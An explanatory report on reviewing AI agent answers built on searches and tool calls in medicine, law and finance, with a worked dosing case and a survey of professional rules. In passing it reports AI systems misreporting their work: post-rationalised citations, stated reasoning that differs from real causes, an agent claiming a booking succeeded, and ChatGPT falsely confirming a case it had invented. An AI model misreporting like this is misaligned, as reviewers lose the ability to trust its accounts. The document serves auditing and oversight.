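# Explaining AI answers that rest on searches and tool calls, for expert review in medicine, law and finance

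## How an answer passes through searches and tools, and what there is to explain

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text by generating more text, one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, a model answers questions using information stored in its numerical parameters during training. This information ends at some date, includes no patient charts or client files, and gives the reader no source to check. Developers therefore connect models to outside sources and tools, such as a search over medical records, a database of court decisions or a calculator. The model sends requests to them and uses the results to write its answer. Engineers usually call such a system an agent.

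When an answer rests on searches and tool calls, the doctor, lawyer or financial analyst who has to check the conclusion (the reviewer) can inspect documents, inputs and intermediate results. But the answer can also go wrong in more places, and a mistake in an early search can reach the final paragraph looking like a properly sourced finding. Explaining such an answer means accounting for the whole run, which is everything the system does between receiving the question and giving its answer.

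### The parts of the system

A typical system has a language model, a retriever, some tools, and a controlling program that joins them.

The language model reads all the text so far and writes the next piece, which may be a note on how to proceed, a request for a search or, at the end, the answer. The model can only write requests in an agreed format. Other software carries them out, because the model cannot open a database itself.

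The retriever searches a document collection and returns passages to the model. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, describes the common design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, and stores the embeddings in a database built for fast similarity searches. When a question comes in, the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's go into the model's input. Closeness reflects similarity in subject and wording. Two blood results that differ only in value and date will get almost the same score, so a similarity search does not favour the newer one unless someone builds in that preference.

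Tools are the other programs the model can use. In a tool call, the model sends a request with inputs (engineers call them arguments), and the tool returns a result. For example, the model might send age, weight and a blood value to a calculator, which returns a number.

The controlling program passes the model's requests to the retriever and the tools, adds the results to the model's input, and ends the run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this program an agent harness, or scaffold, and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same is true of reviewing an answer. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine system that gives a language model a patient's record. Before typing anything, the user selects data sources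 and a time range from a menu. The platform extracts those parts of the record and, if they are too long for the model, splits them into chunks and processes the chunks in parallel. The model makes none of these decisions, but they limit what its answer can include, since a laboratory result outside the chosen time range never reaches it.

### The loop, and a notation for it

The simplest RAG systems search once and then answer. More elaborate ones search and write repeatedly. *AI Insights* gives the example of a system writing a report on renewable energy. The system retrieves documents and drafts the report, finds that the section on government policy is thin and possibly out of date, runs a narrower search for recent policy changes, and revises the draft using the results.

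*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early general statement of this loop. At each step t, the system has a context, c_t, containing everything it has done and received so far. It chooses its next action, a_t, according to a policy, π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. After acting, it receives an observation, adds both the action and the observation to the context, and chooses again. For their question-answering experiments, Yao and colleagues gave the model only three commands. One returned the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, another found the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, and the third submitted the answer.

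They added written thoughts to what counts as an action. A thought such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z" changes nothing outside the system, so no observation comes back. But it lengthens the context, which affects every later choice. Text like this, which gives an account of how a model is reaching its answer, is the model's stated reasoning.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations. With the numbering started at 1, it looks like this:

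τ = (s₁, a₁, o₁, s₂, a₂, o₂, s₃, …)

Here s is the system's internal state at a step, a is the action it takes, and o is the observation it receives. The context is the useful part of the state for a reviewer because it is the part a person can read. If the controlling program keeps everything, each state is the previous one plus the latest action and observation. Whether a run succeeds then depends on the whole sequence, and a single step can look sensible in a run that fails.

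A trace is the stored record of a run's steps, inputs and results. Anthropic also calls it a transcript or trajectory. The company notes that mistakes can spread from step to step and compound. It also notes that the same system may behave differently when given the same task again, so a trace documents only one run.

### Systems of this kind in medicine, law and finance

In medicine, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, an electronic health record system. A clinician can ask which recent laboratory results need attention before an appointment. A separate plugin gives access to nine official public sources, including DailyMed, where a pharmacy team can look up a drug's latest label. According to OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the Epic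 connection can read records but cannot change them or place orders, and users should review the source record "and relevant dates" before relying on a response. Elsewhere in the product, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (16 November 2026) introduces agents that operate healthcare software themselves, and their runs can include clicks and keystrokes as well as searches.

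Dates matter as much in law, where a provision in force last year may have lapsed since. In *LLM Agents in Law*, a survey of legal agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a search system by Wang and Yuan (2025) that checks jurisdiction and temporal validity before it answers. This is also a step in the run, and a reviewer may want to see what the system checked.

For finance, the same survey describes Co-Investigator AI, a system for anti-money-laundering work by Naik and colleagues (2025). It divides an investigation into planning, detection and validation, and its components share a memory. Another model checks the output for regulatory accuracy, and humans oversee the process. An analyst therefore receives a result from several model-driven components, one of which has already checked the others' work.

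### A dosing question

The following case is invented, including the drug. A doctor asks a system what dose to give a man of 80 who weighs 60 kg. The right dose depends on how well his kidneys clear the drug from his blood. Doctors estimate this from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove: the more of it in the blood, the slower the clearance. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, in its version for men, turns the blood value into an estimated clearance in millilitres per minute:

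clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The system takes four steps.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the patient's record for creatinine | 1.0 mg/dL, measured last year |
| 2 | Call the kidney-function calculator with age 80, weight 60 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 50 mL/min |
| 3 | Retrieve the drug label | Halve the dose if clearance is below 40 mL/min |
| 4 | Write the answer | Give the full dose, because clearance is 50 mL/min |

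The calculator is right: (140 − 80) × 60 is 3,600, and 3,600 / 72 is 50. The label is genuine and current. But the record also holds a creatinine result from this week of 1.5 mg/dL. With that value the formula gives 3,600 / 108, or about 33 mL/min. This is below the label's threshold, so the man should receive half the dose the system recommended.

For this patient, the formula reduces to 50 divided by creatinine, so the advice changes to the half dose when creatinine is above 1.25 mg/dL.

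In this notation, the run is τ = (s₁, a₁, o₁, s₂, a₂, o₂, s₃, a₃, o₃, s₄, a₄). It ends with an action because writing the answer returns no observation. The outdated value, 1.0, enters at o₁ and becomes part of s₂. The model copies it into the arguments of a₂, and the calculator uses it to produce the 50 in o₂. The 1.0 need not appear again after that. A reviewer who reads only a₄ sees a plausible clearance and a real label applied correctly.

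### Four questions a reviewer may ask

People who ask for an explanation of an answer like this may want to know what happened in the run, what supports the answer, what influenced it, or how likely it is to be wrong. These questions are easy to confuse, and the dosing case shows why they need separate answers.

The trace records what happened. In the dosing run, the system made a search, a calculation and a retrieval, and then wrote an answer. That list of steps is complete and true, and no step returned an error message, but the advice is still wrong. Whether the reviewer can spot the problem depends partly on how much the trace contains. If it holds the full list of creatinine results with their dates, the reviewer can see this week's 1.5 next to last year's 1.0. Nothing looks odd if it holds only the value that the system chose. Even with the full list, the reviewer has to know that an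 old kidney result should not set a current dose. The system's report of what it did may also differ from what it actually did. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent system that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the reviewer would need to check whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. A source supports a claim if its content justifies the claim, whether or not the model used the source. In the dosing answer, the record supports the claim that the man's creatinine was 1.0 last year, the formula supports the step from a creatinine of 1.0 to a clearance of 50, and the label supports a full dose at a clearance of 50. No source supports the claim that his clearance is 50 now, which the answer makes simply by using the present tense. A reviewer who looks up "creatinine 1.0" in the record will find it and may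 well stop checking.

Cases like this are hard to classify even with careful definitions. In evaluating ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues divide unsupported statements into hallucinations, which have no basis in the source text, and inaccuracies, which contradict it, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Last year's creatinine value is not a hallucination, because it is in the record. It counts as an inaccuracy only if the checker reads the sentence as a statement about today and compares it with this week's result.

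A source or step influences an answer if changing or removing it would change the answer. Replacing the 1.0 in step 1 with 1.5 halves the recommended dose, so the outdated result influenced the advice. Replacing it with 1.2 lowers the clearance to about 42 but doesn't change the dose. It therefore makes sense to ask what influenced a particular part of the answer, which for a prescriber is the dose.

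A source can influence an answer without supporting it, as last year's creatinine did. The label could instead support the answer without having influenced it. Suppose the model had learned this drug's dosing rule in training and would have recommended the full dose at 50 mL/min with or without step 3. The label would still support the recommendation, and citing it would be correct, but deleting it would not change the recommendation. If the label were later revised, the system might keep applying the rule from training and cite the new label for it.

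Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, draw this distinction for citations. In their example, a model is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and looked for a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, so reading the document does not show which one happened. Post-rationalization can also produce a wrong citation, as when a model that already knows the answer cites a page on Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

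Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Requiring support makes sense for judging citations, but it excludes sources that a reviewer looking for an error may need. Last year's creatinine, for example, does not support a statement about the man's present clearance, but it is the source the reviewer needs to find. In a looser and often more useful sense, a citation or stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer, good or bad.

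Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed this gap in practice in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited an article on him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still there. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the model's citations followed planted words in this way for between 9% and 15% of its claims.

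Yao and colleagues presented a model's readable thoughts as a way for people to inspect the basis of its decisions. Chaduvula and colleagues object that such text is self-reported and can differ from the actual causes of behaviour. They recommend comparing it with the log of actions and results. How much this helps depends on the statement. If the dosing system wrote "I used the most recent creatinine", the dates in a full trace would show if this was false. If it wrote "I followed the label", the log would show only that the label arrived before the answer, and the model could still have ignored it.

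Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong requires looking at many runs. Suppose that a hospital audits the system and finds 98 of every 100 doses correct. The figure helps the hospital decide whether to use the system and how much checking to pay for. It does not show a reviewer that the advice for this man is among the other two, or that the creatinine is the thing to check. Published averages have the same limit. OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses drawing on patient records as safe, across 27 kinds of clinical use, but this does not establish whether any one prescription is safe. The reviewer also cannot work out an error rate from a single trace, because the next run on the same question might pick up the 1.5, and the trace does not show how often that happens. Even good support for an answer does not establish the probability that it is correct. An answer based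 on this week's creatinine would still be wrong if the weight in the chart were badly out of date.

Older explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP score each part of a model's input by how far it pushed the output up or down. They suit models that make single predictions. In one experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues, a model labelled job advertisements "IT" or "not IT", and the scores showed which words mattered.

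Applied to the last step of the dosing run, such a method would probably give high scores to "50 mL/min" and to the label's threshold of 40. That would be a fair account of step 4, but the error happened in step 1, which was a separate prediction from a different input. The method can score only words in the context, so it would miss this week's value of 1.5 if that value never entered the context. Scoring every step separately would come closer to explaining the error, but Chaduvula and colleagues point out that a reviewer would also need to know which other actions were open to the system at each step, and would need some way to combine the local scores into an account of the run. In their tests, the scores identified broad patterns across many runs but did not reliably locate the fault in a particular run. Even a perfect score would show only how much "50 mL/min" influenced the output,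 not whether 50 was the right number to use.

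## What doctors, lawyers and financial firms are required to check

Most professional rules concern whether the evidence supports an answer, and hardly any concern what influenced it. The clearest exceptions are rules on credit. Regulators and bar associations wrote a good deal about AI in 2026, but much of it is still proposed or non-binding. The duties of someone who relies on an AI answer are therefore still mainly the older ones: reasonable care for a doctor, competence and honesty towards the court for a lawyer, and giving reasons and keeping records for a lender.

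### Medicine

In the United States, the central test applies to the maker of the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
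3. It supports a health professional's decision by offering recommendations.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces its text. The criteria are law, but the guidance is advisory, so developers may meet the criteria in other ways.

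For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling list the required inputs and how good their quality must be, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the software. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. The inputs behind a recommendation should not omit material information.

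The dosing system would probably get through the first three criteria. A single creatinine result is medical information, and the FDA's examples of exempt software include recommendations on a prescription drug that follow its current label. Software that gives one specific treatment instruction normally fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Criterion 4 is the problem, because the system based its advice on last year's creatinine and left out this week's, which is material information. If it had shown both values with their dates, the doctor could have caught the mistake quickly.

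Criterion 4 is therefore mostly about support. It also touches on what happened in the run, since the FDA wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The developer of a language model could try to meet that request with the model's stated reasoning, but the guidance includes no test of whether that reasoning is faithful. The validation results the FDA asks for give some idea of how often the software is wrong, but only across a group of patients.

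In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Such software remains a device under FDA oversight. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary clinical data can escape device regulation, but software that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours cannot. The agency is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says grows when they have to act urgently.

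Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The revised guidance moves urgency from Criterion 3, where the 2022 version placed it, to Criterion 4, but the overall approach is unchanged. The guidance treats urgency as a feature of the software's intended use, so it does not address ordinary shortage of time. A routine prescription, for example, is presumably not time-critical, even if the doctor has four minutes before the next patient.

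None of this requires the doctor to do the review that the software makes possible. The doctor's duty comes mainly from state malpractice law, which requires the care that a reasonably competent practitioner would have given. That standard doesn't list specific checks for AI answers. A doctor who prescribed the full dose without looking for a recent creatinine result would have trouble defending the decision, whether or not they had used the software.

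### Law

US lawyers are personally responsible for what they submit to a court, under duties that predate language models. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent and forbid them to make false statements of law or fact to a court. The duty of candor also requires them to disclose controlling authority that goes directly against their client if the other side has not mentioned it. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

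The American Bar Association applied its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. How much checking it expects depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. For that kind of work, the lawyer can rely on evidence of how often the tool is wrong instead of checking each claim.

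The rules for court filings are stricter. Before filing, the lawyer has to review the tool's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misstatements of law and the omission of controlling authority. Omissions are harder to catch and require a separate search. Opening every case the answer cites will not turn up a case it should have cited, just as checking "creatinine 1.0" against the record does not turn up the 1.5.

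California is adding a duty to check AI output to its own ethics rules for lawyers. Its State Bar first proposed a comment to the competence rule that would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. This appears stricter than Formal Opinion 512 because it makes no exception for a tool the lawyer has already tested. Another comment, quoted in Pfefferkorn's (2026) *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, would spell out a duty to verify "the accuracy and existence of cited authorities".

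Neither comment was final by autumn. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) reports that the responsible committee broadened the competence requirements in June. The committee then opened another 45-day comment period, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of whether models indicate that the right legal authority is missing, still described the candor change as a proposal.

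The version of California's Senate Bill 574 that the state Senate passed in January would forbid court filings from including any citation that the responsible lawyer had not personally read and verified. World IP Review's *California votes for law to restrict use of genAI by lawyers* (2026) reported the legislature's vote in September. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) still called the measure a bill in October. California also requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output, as Demir notes.

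Texas has proposed a narrower requirement. According to Demir, anyone who signs a filing there would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings (what the courts decided) are not fabricated. A lawyer could truthfully say this of a brief that cites a real case, with its real holding, for a point the case does not support. The older duty of candor would still apply to that misuse.

The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports a proposed advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Because the Florida proposal limits what a lawyer may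 delegate, checking an agent's work afterwards would not make up for a breach.

Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. Of these, 1,264 (57%) dated from 2026. In 933 (42%) of all the matters listed, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and it includes only matters that came to light. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings relied on AI.

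In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of a failed check, a New York lawyer submitted a brief in 2023 containing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. The court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT's confirmation was not an independent check because ChatGPT had also produced the citation. A search of a legal database would have shown that the decision did not exist.

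The mistake was still common three years later. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* describes a Los Angeles case in which a lawyer for State Farm filed several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. The judge set the sanction one cent below the amount that would have required notice to the State Bar.

A tool that searches real case law does not remove the duty to check its output. Demir mentions an October 2026 federal case in which the person who wrote the filings conceded relying on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions without checking them. Wang and Gilpin (2026) argue in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* that developers can now largely deal with invented references by looking them up, and that the harder problem is a real source cited for more than it contains. The tracker's 933 matters suggest that courts are seeing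 many such citations too.

Of the four questions, the legal duties almost entirely concern support. Even a post-rationalized citation is acceptable if the precedent is real, still good law and on point, because the court is not concerned with whether it influenced the model. The duties also don't ordinarily require the lawyer to keep a trace, although one would help show that the inquiry was reasonable.

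### Finance

For fifteen years, US banks managed the risk of their models under a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including validation, ongoing monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get changes made. It is less strict about documentation, which it describes as helpful. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

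In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider it novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance does cover statistical models that turn data into quantitative estimates. If a bank's agent collects an applicant's financial details, passes them to a credit-risk model and writes a recommendation from the score, the guidance covers the credit-risk model but not the agent that chose its inputs. If similar rules applied to the dosing run, they would not cover step 1, where the error happened. They would not cover the calculator either, since the guidance also excludes simple arithmetic. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

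The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence" for what others call AI. It suggests judging risk by the consequences of a failure and by how much the system may do on its own. By these criteria, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text.

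Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's components. A bank may record which data and systems an agent can use and when a person must review the agent's work. The bank's data controls may also cover what the system creates as it works, such as prompts, outputs and logs. The framework sets no new requirements, and almost every item is something a bank "may" do, but it gives a bank a fair idea of what an examiner might ask to see.

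*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners in September. The group's members supervise about 79% of US banks.

This supervisory material mainly covers what happened and how likely a system is to be wrong. Validation and monitoring compare outputs with real outcomes over many cases, but they do not establish why a bank turned down a particular applicant.

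Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

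A lawyer checking a citation needs to confirm that the source supports it, but a lender explaining a refusal also needs to know what influenced the decision. An agent might read an applicant's file, find a loan default that belongs to someone else with the same name, and recommend refusal. Its written explanation might mention only the applicant's short employment history, which is true and could justify a refusal. A reviewer who checks the explanation against the file will find that it holds up. But if removing the default would have changed the recommendation, the stated reason is not the real one, and a lender that sends it out breaks the rule requiring the real reason. The applicant also loses the chance to correct the record.

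The rule does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to show how likely the decision was to be wrong.

Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information used in evaluating it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. This seems to include an agent's search results if they were used in the evaluation. An applicant generally has five years to sue, so a lender that deletes everything at 25 months may be unable to explain its decision if the applicant sues after that.

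Investment advisers must generally keep required records for five years, and broker-dealers for three or six, depending on the type of record. A broker-dealer that stores records electronically must either make them impossible to alter or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change. These rules cover specified kinds of record, such as orders and business communications, but do not mention the intermediate steps of an AI run. Whether a firm must keep a given search or prompt therefore depends on what the firm used it for.

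### The European Union

Most of the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping courts research and interpret the law. It does not cover a law firm's own research tool. Medical software can count as high-risk under a separate rule, if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

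Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of their financial records. Article 12 doesn't specify how much detail an ordinary log must hold, so a log could comply without containing the full text of a search result.

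Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. These requirements resemble the FDA's Criterion 4, but the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person a right to an explanation. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation would cover part of what happened and, depending on how courts interpret "main elements", perhaps some of what influenced the decision.

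Most of this does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain the articles on logging and oversight. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original date of 2 August 2026 has passed. But it relies on the postponed rules to define which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how anyone could use it much before December 2027.

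The General Data Protection Regulation already entitles people in the EU to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, including refusals of credit. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a request for this information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

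The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so even a complete raw trace would probably fail. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

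This comes close to requiring an explanation of what influenced the decision. A lender could say, for example, that the applicant would have passed with two more years of steady income. To say so truthfully, the lender has to know what its system would have decided in that case. US law requires less, because under Regulation B the lender must state the factors but not the size of the change that would have reversed the decision.

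The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply when a human signs off at the end. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### What the three professions need

| | Time to check | What they answer for | When questions may come |
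|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Often minutes | A reasonable decision for this patient | During treatment, or in a later malpractice claim |
| Lawyer | Until the filing deadline | Every authority in the filing | As soon as the other side or the judge looks up a citation |
| US consumer lender | Usually 30 days to notify the applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Up to five years later, in a lawsuit |

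Clinicians don't have time to read a long trace between patients. The most useful explanation shows the few facts that could change the decision, with their dates, next to the recommendation. For the dosing question, those facts are the two creatinine values and the label's threshold.

A lawyer usually has more time and a more repetitive job. They have to open each authority, confirm that it exists, read the relevant part and compare it with the sentence in the brief. The trace mainly helps them find omissions, because the search terms show where the system did and didn't look.

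A lender has the most time for any single decision but the hardest question to answer, and it may have to answer after the staff involved have left and the supplier has withdrawn the model. Rerunning the system is a poor substitute for a record because even the same model may take different steps, so the lender needs to have kept the inputs, the results and the system version. It also has to test early what influenced the decision, because the letter to the applicant goes out within weeks and must give the true reasons.

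## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed

To reconstruct a run, a reviewer needs to know what the model received at each step and what it did next. Much of this information is available only during the run. Afterwards, a patient's record keeps changing, the supplier may replace the model, and the model's exact input text is lost unless the controlling program saved it.

### What to store at each step

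| Item | What a reviewer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Search query, including any filters | Whether the collection lacks a document or the search was too narrow to find it |
| Passages the model received | Whether the model saw the date next to the creatinine of 1.0 |
| Passages the retriever found but rejected | Whether this week's 1.5 turned up and lost out to the 1.0, or never turned up |
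| Document versions | Whether the drug label gave the same threshold on the day of the run |
| Tool inputs | Which creatinine value the calculator received |
| Tool results | Whether the 50 in the answer came from the calculator |
| Errors and retries | Whether an empty result means that nothing exists or that the search failed |
| Model version and settings | Whether a later change in the answers came from a new model |
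| Standing instructions to the model | Whether the developer had told it, say, to use the first result it found |

Rejected passages are easy to overlook when recording a run. A retriever often collects more passages than the model can use, and another program then ranks them and cuts the list. If the retriever found the 1.5 but the ranking program cut it, the hospital can change the ranking. If the retriever never found it, the fault lies in the search or in the connection to the laboratory system.

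Laboratory results need both the date someone took the blood and the date the result reached the record. Suppose a nurse took this week's sample on Monday and the laboratory posted the 1.5 on Tuesday. A run on Monday evening could not have found it, but a reviewer who sees only Monday's date would think the search had missed it.

In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a smaller record for auditors, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan, the tool inputs and results, hashes of the evidence, and policy and fairness information. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Hashes take up little space and can confirm that the label on file today is the one the system read, but they can't recover the old text if the publisher has replaced it and nobody kept a copy. Raza and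 colleagues have not yet tested the packet on a working system.

### The run as a graph

A list of steps leaves the reviewer to work out how they connect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, proposes storing those connections too, as a provenance graph. Its main nodes are artifacts and events. An artifact, such as a laboratory result or a claim, has content that someone can compare with other content. An event, such as a search or a tool call, has an actor and a start and end time. A plain log often puts a tool call, its inputs and its result in one entry. The graph separates them, so a reviewer can follow the result to the steps that used it.

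Labelled links join the nodes. Wang and colleagues define nine types in four families:

| Family | Link | When it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Support | One item's content, taken as given, justifies a claim or a step | Someone judges it afterwards, or the model declares it |
| Meaning | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same time | Same |
| Meaning | Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, means that nobody should go on relying on a claim, stored memory or step | Same |
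| Derivation | Derive | One item copies, extracts, summarises or otherwise transforms another's content | Same |
| Cause | Trigger | A step happened because of an item or an earlier step | The log, if software starts the step automatically; otherwise inference |
| Cause | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if an item or earlier step had been absent or different | Inference only |
| Procedure | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The log |
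| Procedure | Generate | A step produced an item | The log |
| Procedure | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The log, if the store keeps versions; otherwise inference |

In the dosing run, the doctor's question triggers the record search, which generates last year's creatinine of 1.0. The calculator's inputs derive partly from that value, which the model copies into them. The calculator call uses those inputs to generate an output of 50 mL/min. A separate search generates the label passage that gives the threshold of 40. The final writing step uses the calculator's output and the label passage to generate the answer.

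Adding the causal links requires an experiment in which an input is changed or removed to see whether the output changes. Replacing the 1.0 with 1.5 halves the dose, so the writing step depends on last year's result. If deleting the label changes nothing, the label keeps its "use" link but gets no "depend-on" link.

Support links are harder to judge than they look. Someone comparing only the calculator's output with the answer would probably record a link, because both give a clearance of 50. The output is undated, so the judge has to go back to the creatinine result to see the problem.

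If the search never returned this week's creatinine of 1.5, the graph has no node for it. A reviewer who finds the result later can add it, with links showing that it contradicts and invalidates the claim about his present clearance. The new result doesn't contradict last year's 1.0, because each value can be correct for its date. It updates the 1.0 only if the record keeps a single "latest creatinine" field and the new value overwrote the old one.

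Wang and colleagues also define a reduced version of the graph for checking evidence. It keeps the links about meaning and derivation and leaves out the causal and procedural ones. It also adds a "support-candidate" link wherever content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim. In their worked example, a full graph of 20 links is reduced to 11, of which seven are original and four are candidates. In the dosing run, last year's creatinine would get a candidate link to the answer, even if the answer never mentions the value. That gives the reviewer a reason to open the result and check its date, though the reduced graph can't show whether the value changed the dose.

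### Which links a reviewer can trust

As each step runs, the software running it can log what the step used and what it generated. If the log records that the calculator received 1.0 and returned 50, a reviewer can normally treat that as a fact, provided the logging works and nobody has altered the file.

People or other models infer further links afterwards. To judge support, someone reads a passage and a claim and decides whether the passage justifies the claim. Careful judges can disagree, so Wang and colleagues ask them to decide in advance how strong the justification must be and to report how often they agree.

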